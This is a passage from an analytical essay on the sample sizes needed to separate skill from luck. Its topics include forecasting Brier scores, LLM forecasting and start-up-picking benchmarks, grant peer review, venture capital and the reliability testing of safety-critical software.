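The forecaster can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from forecasting 70%, 0.25 from forecasting 50%, and 0.30 from forecasting 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

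Raw scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because the first term is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave language models about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to the internet. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Someone who gave the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question would have scored 0.216, so the Claude models beat that baseline by at most 0.033.

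### How large an error has to be to show

Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability p, and a rival states p + δ. The gap between their scores on one question is

(p + δ − x)² − (p − x)² = δ² + 2δ(p − x).

Since x averages p, the expected gap is δ². The standard deviation of x is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than ½, so the standard deviation of the gap is at most δ. The sample-size rule then gives

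n ≤ 7.84 × (δ/δ²)² = 7.84/δ².

An error of 10 percentage points worsens the rival's score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves the gap by up to 0.1. If the error varies between questions, the same formula holds with δ as the root-mean-square error.

| Error δ | Expected gap | Questions needed at even odds | Questions needed if p = 90% | Chance that the rival leads after 100 questions at even odds |
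|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 196 | 71 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 784 | 282 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3,136 | 1,129 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 19,600 | 7,056 | 42% |

The 784 questions needed for an error of 0.10 match the 784 even bets a 55% player needs because the gap between two Brier scores works like a bet between the forecasters. The price of the bet is halfway between their forecasts, and the stake is proportional to their disagreement. If the better forecaster correctly says 50% and the rival says 60%, the price is 55%, which gives the better forecaster the same ratio of edge to noise as the 55% player.

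*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) reports the same 16% chance for 100 questions and a 2% chance for 400. MacKay also notes that the all-knowing forecaster is fictional, so in practice an evaluator must compare two people who are both wrong to some degree. The noise in that comparison depends on how much they disagree. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the gap between their average scores over 100 questions has a standard error of at most 0.01, so his rule of thumb is that a gap above 0.02 over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck.

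That rule protects against false claims, but it misses most real differences. Even if one of the two forecasters knew the true probabilities, the expected gap would be only 0.01, and that forecaster would pass the threshold about 16% of the time. Two imperfect forecasters are even harder to tell apart. If the true probability is 50% and their forecasts are 47% and 57%, they still disagree by 10 points, but the expected gap falls to 0.07² − 0.03² = 0.004. The evaluator then needs about 4,900 questions, compared with 784 when one forecaster knows the true probabilities.

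MacKay's own victory shows how little a contest can settle about who forecasts best. In 2010 the mathematics department at York held a tournament in which entrants gave probabilities of a win, draw or loss for the 64 matches of the football World Cup. MacKay won with 0.298 on a three-outcome version of the Brier score, compared with the 0.333 he would have scored by giving each outcome a probability of one-third. His head of department came second, 0.002 behind, by copying probabilities from bookmakers' odds.

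MacKay thinks the winner would have needed a margin of about 0.02 to show that he was the best forecaster, and concludes that the winner probably got lucky. If the true difference between the two men were 0.002, MacKay's estimate of the noise implies that detecting it would take about 12,500 matches, or nearly 200 World Cups of that size. He thinks the ranks of the top 15 to 20 players are uncertain by three to five places in either direction.

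### Beating the market price

Prediction markets and bookmakers publish good forecasts that anyone can copy, so a forecaster may get a low Brier score just by repeating their prices. *Foresight Arena*, a contest for AI agents on Polymarket questions, therefore subtracts the agent's Brier score from the market price's score. The difference is the agent's edge over the market, which is zero for an agent that repeats the price.

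Its Proposition 2 gives the variance of this edge on one question as 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the true probability, b is the market price and p is the agent's forecast. This is the variance derived above, with the market as the rival. Proposition 3 uses it to calculate the number of predictions needed, which is 0.139 divided by the square of the edge. This assumes a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, independent questions, a true probability of one-half and a distance of 0.15 between the agent's forecast and the price.

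| Edge over the market | Predictions, one-sided test | Predictions, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 7,056 |

Because the distance is fixed at 0.15, the table doesn't show how accurate an agent in the second row would have to be. If the agent differs from the market price by 15 points on every question and has an edge of 0.02, its probabilities are off by less than 1 point and the market's by about 14. A busy market is unlikely to be that wrong. With an edge of 0.005 at the same distance, the agent would be off by about 6 points and the market by about 9, which is more plausible.

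The number of predictions needed also depends on how far the agent departs from the price. An agent that departs by only 7 points, and is right each time, has the same edge of 0.005. But it needs about 1,240 predictions instead of 5,567, because smaller disagreements produce less noise.

The scores in *Foresight Arena* come from a simulation, according to its results section, although its introduction describes a live evaluation. The agents have the names of real models, but the names are placeholders, so the scores are not evidence about those models. In the simulation, the three best agents had edges between 0.003 and 0.005 after about 350 predictions, and none was statistically significant. Detecting edges from 0.003 to 0.008 would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions. The contest's designers think 200 rounds of seven questions a year are realistic, so an agent with an edge of 0.005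 would have to compete for about four years before the edge could be detected.

### Questions and models that share their luck

These numbers hold only if luck on one question is independent of luck on the others, which is often not the case. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on questions from Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting. She notes that economic questions often come in sets, such as whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. One published figure settles all of them. Suppose 784 questions come in groups of ten that depend on the same event, and the gaps between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. By the formula for effective sample size, these questions carry as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the evaluator would need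 about 4,300 of them to match 784 independent questions.

Asking the same question several times has a similar effect. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several language-model agents search the news and a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts. One test has 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 prediction markets with five forecast dates each. The market price scored better than the system (0.1106 against 0.1258), with a p-value of 0.057. That p-value comes from resampling individual questions, as if the five dates had separate outcomes. If the score gaps between the market and the system had a correlation of 0.8 across the five dates, the test would be as informative as about 380 independent questions, and the market's lead would be less than one standard error.

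Language models also tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions. At that correlation, three models carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and Spiro sees them as a single noisy oracle. The correlation is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it looks, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcomes. Even if two forecasters both knew the true probabilities, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

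Lu's main test gave 12 models the same 334 questions. As evidence about whether language models in general forecast better than people, it is much closer to 334 trials than to 4,008 (12 × 334).

Shared errors help an evaluator rank the models, because they cancel in a paired comparison. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the squared errors of Claude models, but their margins of error were still wide. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1 on 1,501 questions, with a 95% range from 0.001 to 0.017. That difference would not be significant after correcting for the five comparisons made. The other three comparisons between Claude models were not significant either. With the same noise, detecting a true gap of 0.005 would take about 7,800 questions.

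### AI systems against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, the most widely used academic test of AI forecasting, keeps adding questions whose answers aren't known yet. It also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Alur and colleagues compared their system with the median superforecaster on each question. Lu compared OpenAI's o3 with experts Metaculus paid to forecast some of the same questions.

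| Comparison | Questions | AI system | Experts | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, original ForecastBench set | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | p = 0.15 |
| AIA Forecaster, snapshot of August 2025 | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | p = 0.09 |
| AIA Forecaster, questions from prediction markets | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | p = 0.43 |
| o3, main Metaculus set | 334 (experts: 157) | 0.1352 | 0.1573 | standard errors 0.0097 and 0.0189 |
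| o3, later Metaculus set | 130 (experts: 41) | 0.1375 | 0.1222 | standard errors 0.0156 and 0.0309 |

Alur and colleagues accurately call their system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but this doesn't establish that the two are equal. If the observed gap of 0.0034 on the original set were real, detecting it would take between about 1,900 and 3,700 questions, depending on whether the reported p-value is one-sided or two-sided. The test is more informative about larger differences. A survey of the general public scored 0.1451 on the same questions, and the system's lead over the public is far too large to be luck. The three rows are not separate confirmations, since the 76 market questions belong to the original set and the later snapshot probably overlaps with it.

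More questions would also not remove the risk that the system had seen some of the outcomes, because it made its forecasts after the events, using searches meant to return only older news. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the cutoff, and they excluded some of the worst web pages. Knowing the outcomes of about 15 of the 498 questions would be enough to produce the system's whole lead over the superforecasters. In a different test of another model, OSS-120b, Alur and colleagues found leaks affecting 57% of the questions and dismissed its apparently record score.

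Lu's figures don't support her conclusion that experts still significantly outperform the models. She compares o3's mean score of 0.1352 with the experts' median score of 0.0225. The worst misses make up much of a mean Brier score, but a median doesn't reflect how bad they were. The experts' mean was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's, but the difference is only about one standard error, and the experts scored better in the later set. The two groups also answered different numbers of questions, so a fairer test would compare them only on the questions both answered.

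Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI systems. According to Spiro, these systems improved steadily in 2024 and 2025 but still performed worse than its professional forecasters. Alur and colleagues say the series offers only 48 questions for comparing models with people. With 48 questions and forecasts that typically differ by 0.1, the true gap must be about 0.04 to have an 80% chance of being detected. Superforecasters' lead over the general public on ForecastBench was smaller, at 0.034.

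ForecastBench changed its official measure in March 2026. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains the new measure, which adjusts each Brier score for the question's estimated difficulty, averages the results and converts the average to 100 × (1 − √average). Without the difficulty adjustment, the system's average Brier score of 0.1076 becomes 67.2 and the superforecasters' 0.1110 becomes 66.7. The adjustment makes comparisons fairer when forecasters answered different questions. When they answered the same questions, it subtracts the same amount from both average Brier scores, so the gap between those averages doesn't change.

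### The same models on two exchanges

Scoring profits instead of forecasts adds a different kind of noise. When Zhang and colleagues had six models trade, the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. On Kalshi, the models traded for 57 days and chose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets. On Polymarket, they could search the whole exchange but traded for only the last four weeks. These returns can't show on which exchange the models forecast better, because the choice of markets, the tools and the length of the test all differed.

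The size of the stakes alone can turn good forecasts into losses. If a player wins 55 of 100 even-money bets, staking 10% of the account each time increases it by 65%, while staking 25% each time cuts it roughly in half. MacKay's account of the Kelly rule, which sets stakes to maximize long-run growth, gives 10% as the best stake at this win rate.

Win rates are no better as a measure of forecasting. Zhang and colleagues highlight an early version of Grok 4.20 that won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket. For contracts that pay a dollar, that win rate makes money if they cost 60 cents each but loses about 11% of the stake if they cost 80 cents. In three days of simulated trading, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi, so its return there was 0%, higher than that of all six models that traded there with real money.

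Zhang and colleagues defend profit as a measure because a model can earn it only by being right where the crowd is wrong. This is a fair objection to raw Brier scores, which don't require a model to beat the crowd. Alur and colleagues note that the best language-model system in the original ForecastBench study scored 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the market prices in its instructions. But subtracting the market's Brier score, as *Foresight Arena* does, also shows whether a model beats the crowd, without mixing in stakes and timing. Profit is the better measure for deciding whether to let an agent manage money, because choosing stakes is part of that job.

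### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. Someone who wants to finish first may do better by lying. Suppose one question remains, and a contestant trails the leader by 0.1 in total Brier score. Both believe the event has a 60% chance. If both forecast 60%, the gap stays the same and the contestant loses. If the contestant instead forecasts 100% and the event happens, they score 0 against the leader's 0.16 and win. Exaggerating worsens their expected score on the question from 0.24 to 0.40, but raises their chance of winning the contest from zero to 60%.

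The leader has the opposite incentive, to copy the nearest rival's forecasts so that the gap between them cannot change. MacKay did nearly this in 2010. With a few matches left, he switched to more cautious probabilities than those he had calculated. He then realized that they almost exactly matched the bookmakers' probabilities, which his head of department had been submitting throughout. The department later adopted the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a player gave to the actual outcome, and is minus infinity if that probability was zero. Some players still put all their probability on one outcome near the end and finished with minus infinity.

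MacKay recommends collecting every forecast in advance, which prevents these late manoeuvres, but forecasters can still gain by being erratic. Suppose a perfect forecaster faces 20 rivals over 100 questions at even odds, and each rival is off by 10 points in a random direction on every question. Each rival has about a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, who therefore has a 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, chance of finishing first. Adding random errors like theirs would raise that chance to 1 in 21, or nearly 5%. Over 784 questions, the perfect forecaster would finish first about 95% of the time by forecasting honestly.

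Any reward that isn't proportional to the score can distort forecasts in this way, including a bonus for passing a threshold. The square root in ForecastBench's new index also does so in principle. On a single question, someone who believes the probability is 60% can expect an index of 52 if they say 60% and 60 if they say 100%, though the distortion becomes negligible over hundreds of questions. If pay falls in proportion to a forecaster's average Brier score, the forecaster can expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe.

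## What can results say about grants and investments when a few successes carry most of the value?

A forecaster gets a score on every question, but someone who funds research, charities or start-ups may wait years and then learn only that most of the projects failed. Some funders plan for this. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, described its approach as "hits-based giving". It was willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the rare successes were large enough to make up for the failures.

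Its example compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, but ten safe grants would prevent 5,000 deaths, while ten risky ones would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of preventing none.

A run of failures is therefore compatible with both good and bad judgment. If a worse funder picks grants that each have a 5% chance of success, ten grants in a row will all fail 60% of the time. An evaluator who initially considers the two funders equally likely should, after seeing ten failures, put the probability that this is the worse funder at 63%.

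Famous successes don't establish that hits-based giving works either. Open Philanthropy cites the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. It acknowledges in a footnote that these examples may reflect survivorship bias, since nobody has counted the failed projects behind each success. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* adds more successes, such as support for David Baker's protein-design laboratory before he won the Nobel Prize, and some disappointments, such as gene-drive research that hasn't yet saved lives from malaria. Neither list gives a success rate. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post proposing a study of the question, raises the concern that the approach could amount to giving at random if funders select grants poorly.

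### Counting successes

Suppose that every grant either succeeds or fails, and that two funders have true success rates of p₁ and p₂. The sample-size rule for comparing two agents becomes

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² grants from each funder.

Telling a funder with a 20% success rate from one with a 10% rate takes about 200 grants from each, or ten years at 20 grants a year. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 grants from each, or 116 years at the same pace.

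In both comparisons, one funder succeeds twice as often as the other, and the number of successes needed to tell them apart is similar. The 200 grants would produce about 40 successes for the better funder and 20 for the worse, and the 2,300 grants about 46 and 23. The number of successes is therefore a better guide than the number of grants to how much a record can show. A foundation with five successes from 1,000 grants has too few successes for its record to show much.

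Coefficient Giving says its staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track those forecasts. This is a good way to learn about common outcomes, such as whether a new organisation will hire a director within a year, but it doesn't help much with the rare successes that carry most of the value. Using Brier scores, it would take about 3,100 grants to show that a correct forecast of 1% beats a forecast of 2%.

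### Why the average settles so slowly

Counting successes also treats them all as equal, but the case for hits-based giving depends on some being worth far more than others. The values have a heavy tail, meaning a few extreme results make up much of the total. The usual mathematical model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a bet returns more than x times the minimum is x⁻ᵃ. The lower the tail index a, the heavier the tail. With an index of 1.5, about one bet in 32 returns more than ten times the minimum, and one in 1,000 returns more than a hundred times.

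When the index a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the sample-size rule has no finite standard deviation to use. If the index is above 1, the distribution still has an average, and a long enough record will approach it, but slowly, because single results are so large. The largest of n bets is typically around n^(1/a) times the minimum, since about one bet in n exceeds that size. With an index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the largest of 100 bets is about 22 and adds 0.22 to the average. The largest of 800 bets is about 86 and adds 0.11. Halving the largest bet's contribution to the average therefore took eight times as many bets, compared with four times under the square-root rule. For any index between 1 and 2, it takes 2^(a/(a − 1)) times as many.

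| Tail index | Bets needed to halve the error | Share of expected value from the best 1 bet in 1,000 | Mean size of the largest of 100 bets | Expected total of 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 10% | 58 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 64 times as many | 32% | 258 | 600 |

With an index of 1.2, almost a third of the expected value comes from bets so good that they turn up once in 1,000 attempts. Nine out of ten funders who make 100 bets will never have had one. Most of their records therefore understate what their judgment is worth on average, and the few records that contain a giant hit overstate it. The usual calculation gives no warning, because any list of actual results has a finite standard deviation. (Real grants can't have infinite variance, since nobody can save more lives than there are. But if the ceiling is far above anything in the record, the average will settle just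 as slowly.)

Heavy tails also make rankings fragile. Suppose two funders each spend $100 million on 100 grants. Funder A's grants produce benefits worth $200 million, including $150 million from one grant. Funder B's produce $160 million, including $30 million from the largest. A is ahead by $40 million, but if we drop each funder's best grant, B is ahead by $80 million. I would trust neither ranking. Dropping the best grant excludes the kind of success a hits-based funder is trying to achieve, while keeping it makes the ranking depend on a single grant. Shrinking each average toward the group's doesn't solve this, because that formula also needs the variance.

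### Do review panels pick the better grants?

An agency with tens of thousands of grants can ask an easier question, whether its reviewers' scores predict anything at all. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this in 2015 on more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH committees give each application a percentile score, where 0 is the best. Li and Agha compared these scores with the publications, citations and patents that followed, allowing for the field, the year and the applicant's earlier work. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents. The link was strongest for the most-cited papers, which matters if a few papers account for most of the value.

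Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score identifies the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

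These two analyses are mostly compatible, though people often read them as contradicting each other. Fang and colleagues also report that each percentile point was associated with 9.6 citations, so a ten-point advantage was worth about 96 citations per grant on average. The typical spread between grants was about 600 citations, too large for a single comparison to reveal an advantage of 96. Across a portfolio, about 620 grants in each group would be enough to detect it, and the grants in this reanalysis average more than 3,500 a year.

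Some of the 96 may be spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, so later grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same committee and year, and they still found a link between scores and citations, though over a wider range of scores.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* draws a stronger conclusion from the reanalysis, that reviewers can spot the top 2% but there is essentially no signal between 2% and 20%. Fang and colleagues found no significant differences in citations between neighbouring scores beyond 2, but their test was too weak to show that the signal stops there. With only about 4,900 grants at each score, a true difference of 9.6 citations between neighbours would reach significance about one time in eight.

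One reason that scores predict so little is that reviewers disagree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was between 0.18 and 0.29. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

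kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Norwegian Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good", and the Foundation Dam would need 14. They averaged fewer than five. Replacing eccentric reviewers wouldn't help much, because stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Reviewers also seem to disagree most about the top applications, where the choice matters most. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of that gap, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one. Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are right, because fourteen reviewers who share the same fashionable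 opinion will produce a very reliable score that may have no predictive value.

### How early luck can turn into a real edge

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, also depend on rare large successes, yet their results seem to repeat from one fund to the next, which looks like strong evidence of skill. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) cites a 2005 finding by Kaplan and Schoar that the returns of successive funds from the same private equity firm have a correlation of nearly 0.5. A firm whose last fund was one standard deviation above average could expect its next to be about half a standard deviation above average.

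Nanda and colleagues looked at individual investments to find out why success persists. Their data cover 46,013 investments between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE (2019), Samila's business school. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the firm's later investments went public at a rate up to 8% higher, though this effect faded with time. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, and firms did not stay good at choosing them. After early success, firms invested more often in later rounds and in larger groups of investors. Nanda and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the persistence is that good companies seek out investors who have already had a success.

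A toy model illustrates how this could happen. Suppose 100 firms have identical judgment, and each of their first ten investments has a 10% chance of success. By luck alone, about 26 firms will have two or more successes. Suppose founders then bring their best ideas to those firms, so that 15% of the lucky firms' later investments succeed, compared with 8% of the other firms'. After about 320 later investments each, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a lucky firm and an unlucky one. The difference would be real and likely to continue, but it would not be evidence that the lucky firm is better at picking companies.

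An edge that comes from reputation is good enough for someone choosing a fund to invest in, but not for someone hiring a partner away from the firm, because the reputation stays behind. The evidence that early success creates this edge is indirect, since early successes weren't assigned at random and some differences in ability may not have been measured. Still, a long winning record in venture capital can't establish judgment on its own, however many investments it contains, because early luck may have improved the later investments, whereas it didn't improve the later cards or questions in the poker and forecasting examples.

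### Language models as investors

Researchers have begun testing whether language models can pick start-ups. These tests remove the problem of access, since every model chooses from the same list. The largest such test is *VCBench*, by Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), which has 9,000 anonymous profiles of founders, mostly American. Models predict each founder's success or failure from what was known about the founder before the company existed. The test counts 810 founders as successes because their company sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million.

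With 810 successes, the test should be informative, but some models pick very few founders. How informative it is about those models depends on how many successes are among their picks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Chen and colleagues report for each sixth of the data.

| Model | Founders picked | Successes among them | Success rate of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 449 | 131 | 29% |
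| o3 | 134 | 57 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 35 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 24 | 57% |

DeepSeek-V3's lead in the last column is based on only 42 picks out of 9,000. It made no picks in one of the sixths, and its success rate in the other five ranged from 42% to 83%. This is too little data to tell whether it picks better than GPT-5. GPT-4o's 29% success rate is much more reliable, and is more than three times the 9% that random picks would achieve.

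Chen and colleagues conclude that several models beat leading venture capital firms, whose picks succeed 5.6% of the time in a market where the average is 1.9%. They warn that their test may exaggerate the models' advantage because 9% of its cases are successes. But if GPT-4o made errors at the same rates in a market with 1.9% successes, about 7.5% of its picks would succeed, still more than the firms' 5.6%. I find other differences between the test and real investing more troubling. A company that sold for $50 million seems to count as neither a success nor a failure, so the test may leave out the middling cases that make real choices hard. The firms, unlike the models, also had to persuade founders to take their money.

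Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. When Chen and colleagues left in details such as the names of companies and universities, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 46%, and o3 found 21% of the successful founders instead of 7%. Richer information could explain part of this, but the researchers suspect that more of it came from the models recognising founders. After they anonymised the profiles, a model without web access could still name 1.3% of the successful founders in a sample. At that rate, it could name about ten of all 810 successful founders, which is a lot compared with DeepSeek-V3's 24 correct picks. Chen and colleagues, however, found no explicit identifications in the predictions they checked. Anonymising the profiles also doesn't remove what any recent model has learned about which industries boomed after 2010.

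Other researchers have handled the problem differently. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) reports its main results with the old GPT-3.5 because newer models, which scored higher, might have seen the test companies during training. *DealsFlow* (2026) tests a system that rates investments using retrieved documents, and checks how much of the system's performance one could get from the amount of available evidence alone. This check is sensible because successful companies leave more evidence. The paper's main test has 142 holdings old enough to judge.

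The cleanest solution is to predict outcomes that haven't happened yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which large language models ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects launched after the models' training ended and were still raising money when the models ranked them. The rank correlation between predictions and the amounts raised was 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 0.04 and 0.45 for the human evaluators, who included 346 managers and three trained investors.

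Each model made 870 comparisons, but among only 30 projects. With 30 projects, the 95% range for a correlation of 0.74 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.87, without adjusting for the choice of the best of several models. If the model's and human's errors were independent, the gap between the model's 0.74 and the human's 0.45 would be about 1.7 standard errors. The tournament is good evidence that some models can predict fundraising, but weaker evidence that they do it better than the best people. It also tested predictions of Kickstarter fundraising, which is very different from building a company worth $500 million.

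### Language models as grant reviewers

Tests on research proposals avoid the wait for results by using expert judgments instead. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared human experts' scores for 2,267 recent British applications with scores from six fairly small open models. The best model's scores, from Gemma 3 27B, had a mean correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Their correlation with the scores of final panel members was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. The panellists had read the reviewers' scores before giving their own, which probably accounts for some of their agreement.

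*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) likewise found models weaker than experts at judging old Swedish proposals, and suggests using them for triage or to break ties. That may be a reasonable way to save reviewers' time, but neither study includes any known research successes. A model that agreed perfectly with reviewers would be as weak as they are at predicting citations. Thelwall and colleagues accept that there is no gold standard, and argue that outcomes would be an unfair one because a good idea for a vaccine can fail through side effects that nobody could foresee. Because luck can decide the outcome of a single proposal in this way, a test based on outcomes should use thousands of them.

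### The applicants nobody funded

Even a patient funder has only part of the evidence it needs. Chen and colleagues wait eight years before counting a company as a failure. A funder that waited as long and made 20 grants a year would have made 160 grants before it could count the first as a failure. By then, the staff who chose that first grant may have left.

A more basic problem is that funders rarely learn how the projects they rejected would have done. Suppose 5% of a foundation's grants succeed. The foundation chose very well if only 1% of the rejected projects would have succeeded with the same money, but no better than chance if 5% would have. Venture capitalists can sometimes see a company they turned down succeed with someone else's investment, but a rejected research project usually doesn't happen. If it does go ahead with less money, a poor result may reflect the lack of money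 rather than the quality of the idea. Li and Agha studied only funded grants for this reason, so they couldn't directly test whether the NIH was turning away its best applications.

Lotteries could fill much of this gap. Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the agency then choose among those at random or according to its priorities. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. They argue mainly that this would save effort that adds little accuracy. The proposal goes too far, because their own analysis found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, and a lottery over the whole 20% would ignore that information. An agency could fund the very top applications outright and use a lottery for the others.

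I think the better argument for a lottery is that it is an experiment. If an agency scores every application, keeps the scores, and draws the winners by lot, it can later compare the results of high-scoring and low-scoring winners. Both groups were funded, so funding can't explain the difference. Comparing winners with losers also shows what the funding achieved. The lottery provides a baseline of random choice for judging any selector, whether a panel, a programme officer or a language model. Doubters of hits-based giving were asking for this comparison.

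An agency can test its ranking by awarding only some of its grants by lot. An agency that makes 3,500 grants a year could award nine-tenths of them by rank and the rest by lot among eligible applicants whom the ranking would have rejected. If the ranked grants receive 96 more citations on average, and citations vary as much as in the NIH data, about 350 lottery grants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agency would make that many in one year, though it would then have to wait for the citations. Even telling a 2% rate of major successes from a 1% rate would take only about 950 lottery grants, or under three years of them. The experiment lowers the quality of the agency's grants only if the ranking is good, and then only for the tenth awarded by lot. A foundation that makes 20 grants a year would award just two by lot and need more than 170 years to detect even the difference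 in citations, so small funders can learn this way only if they pool their lotteries.

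## Why do rare, high-stakes outcomes put the needed number of trials out of reach?

A funder waiting for rare successes sees one now and then, but the operators of a reactor or an airliner hope never to see the event that matters most, a disaster. A careful operator and a careless but lucky one can both have records with no disasters. The sample-size rule doesn't help here because it uses the standard deviation of the results, and the measured standard deviation is zero when no disasters have occurred.

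### The rule of three

An evaluator can still ask how likely a disaster could be before a clean record became surprising. If each independent trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

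If no disaster occurs in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that the disaster rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred trials without a disaster therefore rule out a rate above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

These numbers apply only if no disaster happens during the test. If one does, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. A system only somewhat safer than the limit will usually fail the test. If its true rate is 1 disaster in 20,000 trials, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a disaster. To have an 80% chance, it must be about 13 times safer than the limit.

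### A million years of testing

Safety engineers met this problem early because aircraft makers wanted computers to run flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for about ten billion hours before failing, so testers running a single copy would wait 1,141,550 years to see one failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

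Even at the target rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the target is not as strict as it sounds.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system. After it has run for some time without failing, the observer should give it a 50% chance of running for as long again. For example, a thousand hours without failure justify a 50% chance of another thousand. To be 50% confident of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, an observer must practically believe before the test begins that the system will run that long.

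That belief could come from the developer's earlier work, but past projects are few. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which a method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next, if the observer again starts with no opinion. After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. Even this figure is valid only if somebody could tell whether the first ten systems met their targets.

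### How many miles show that a car is safe?

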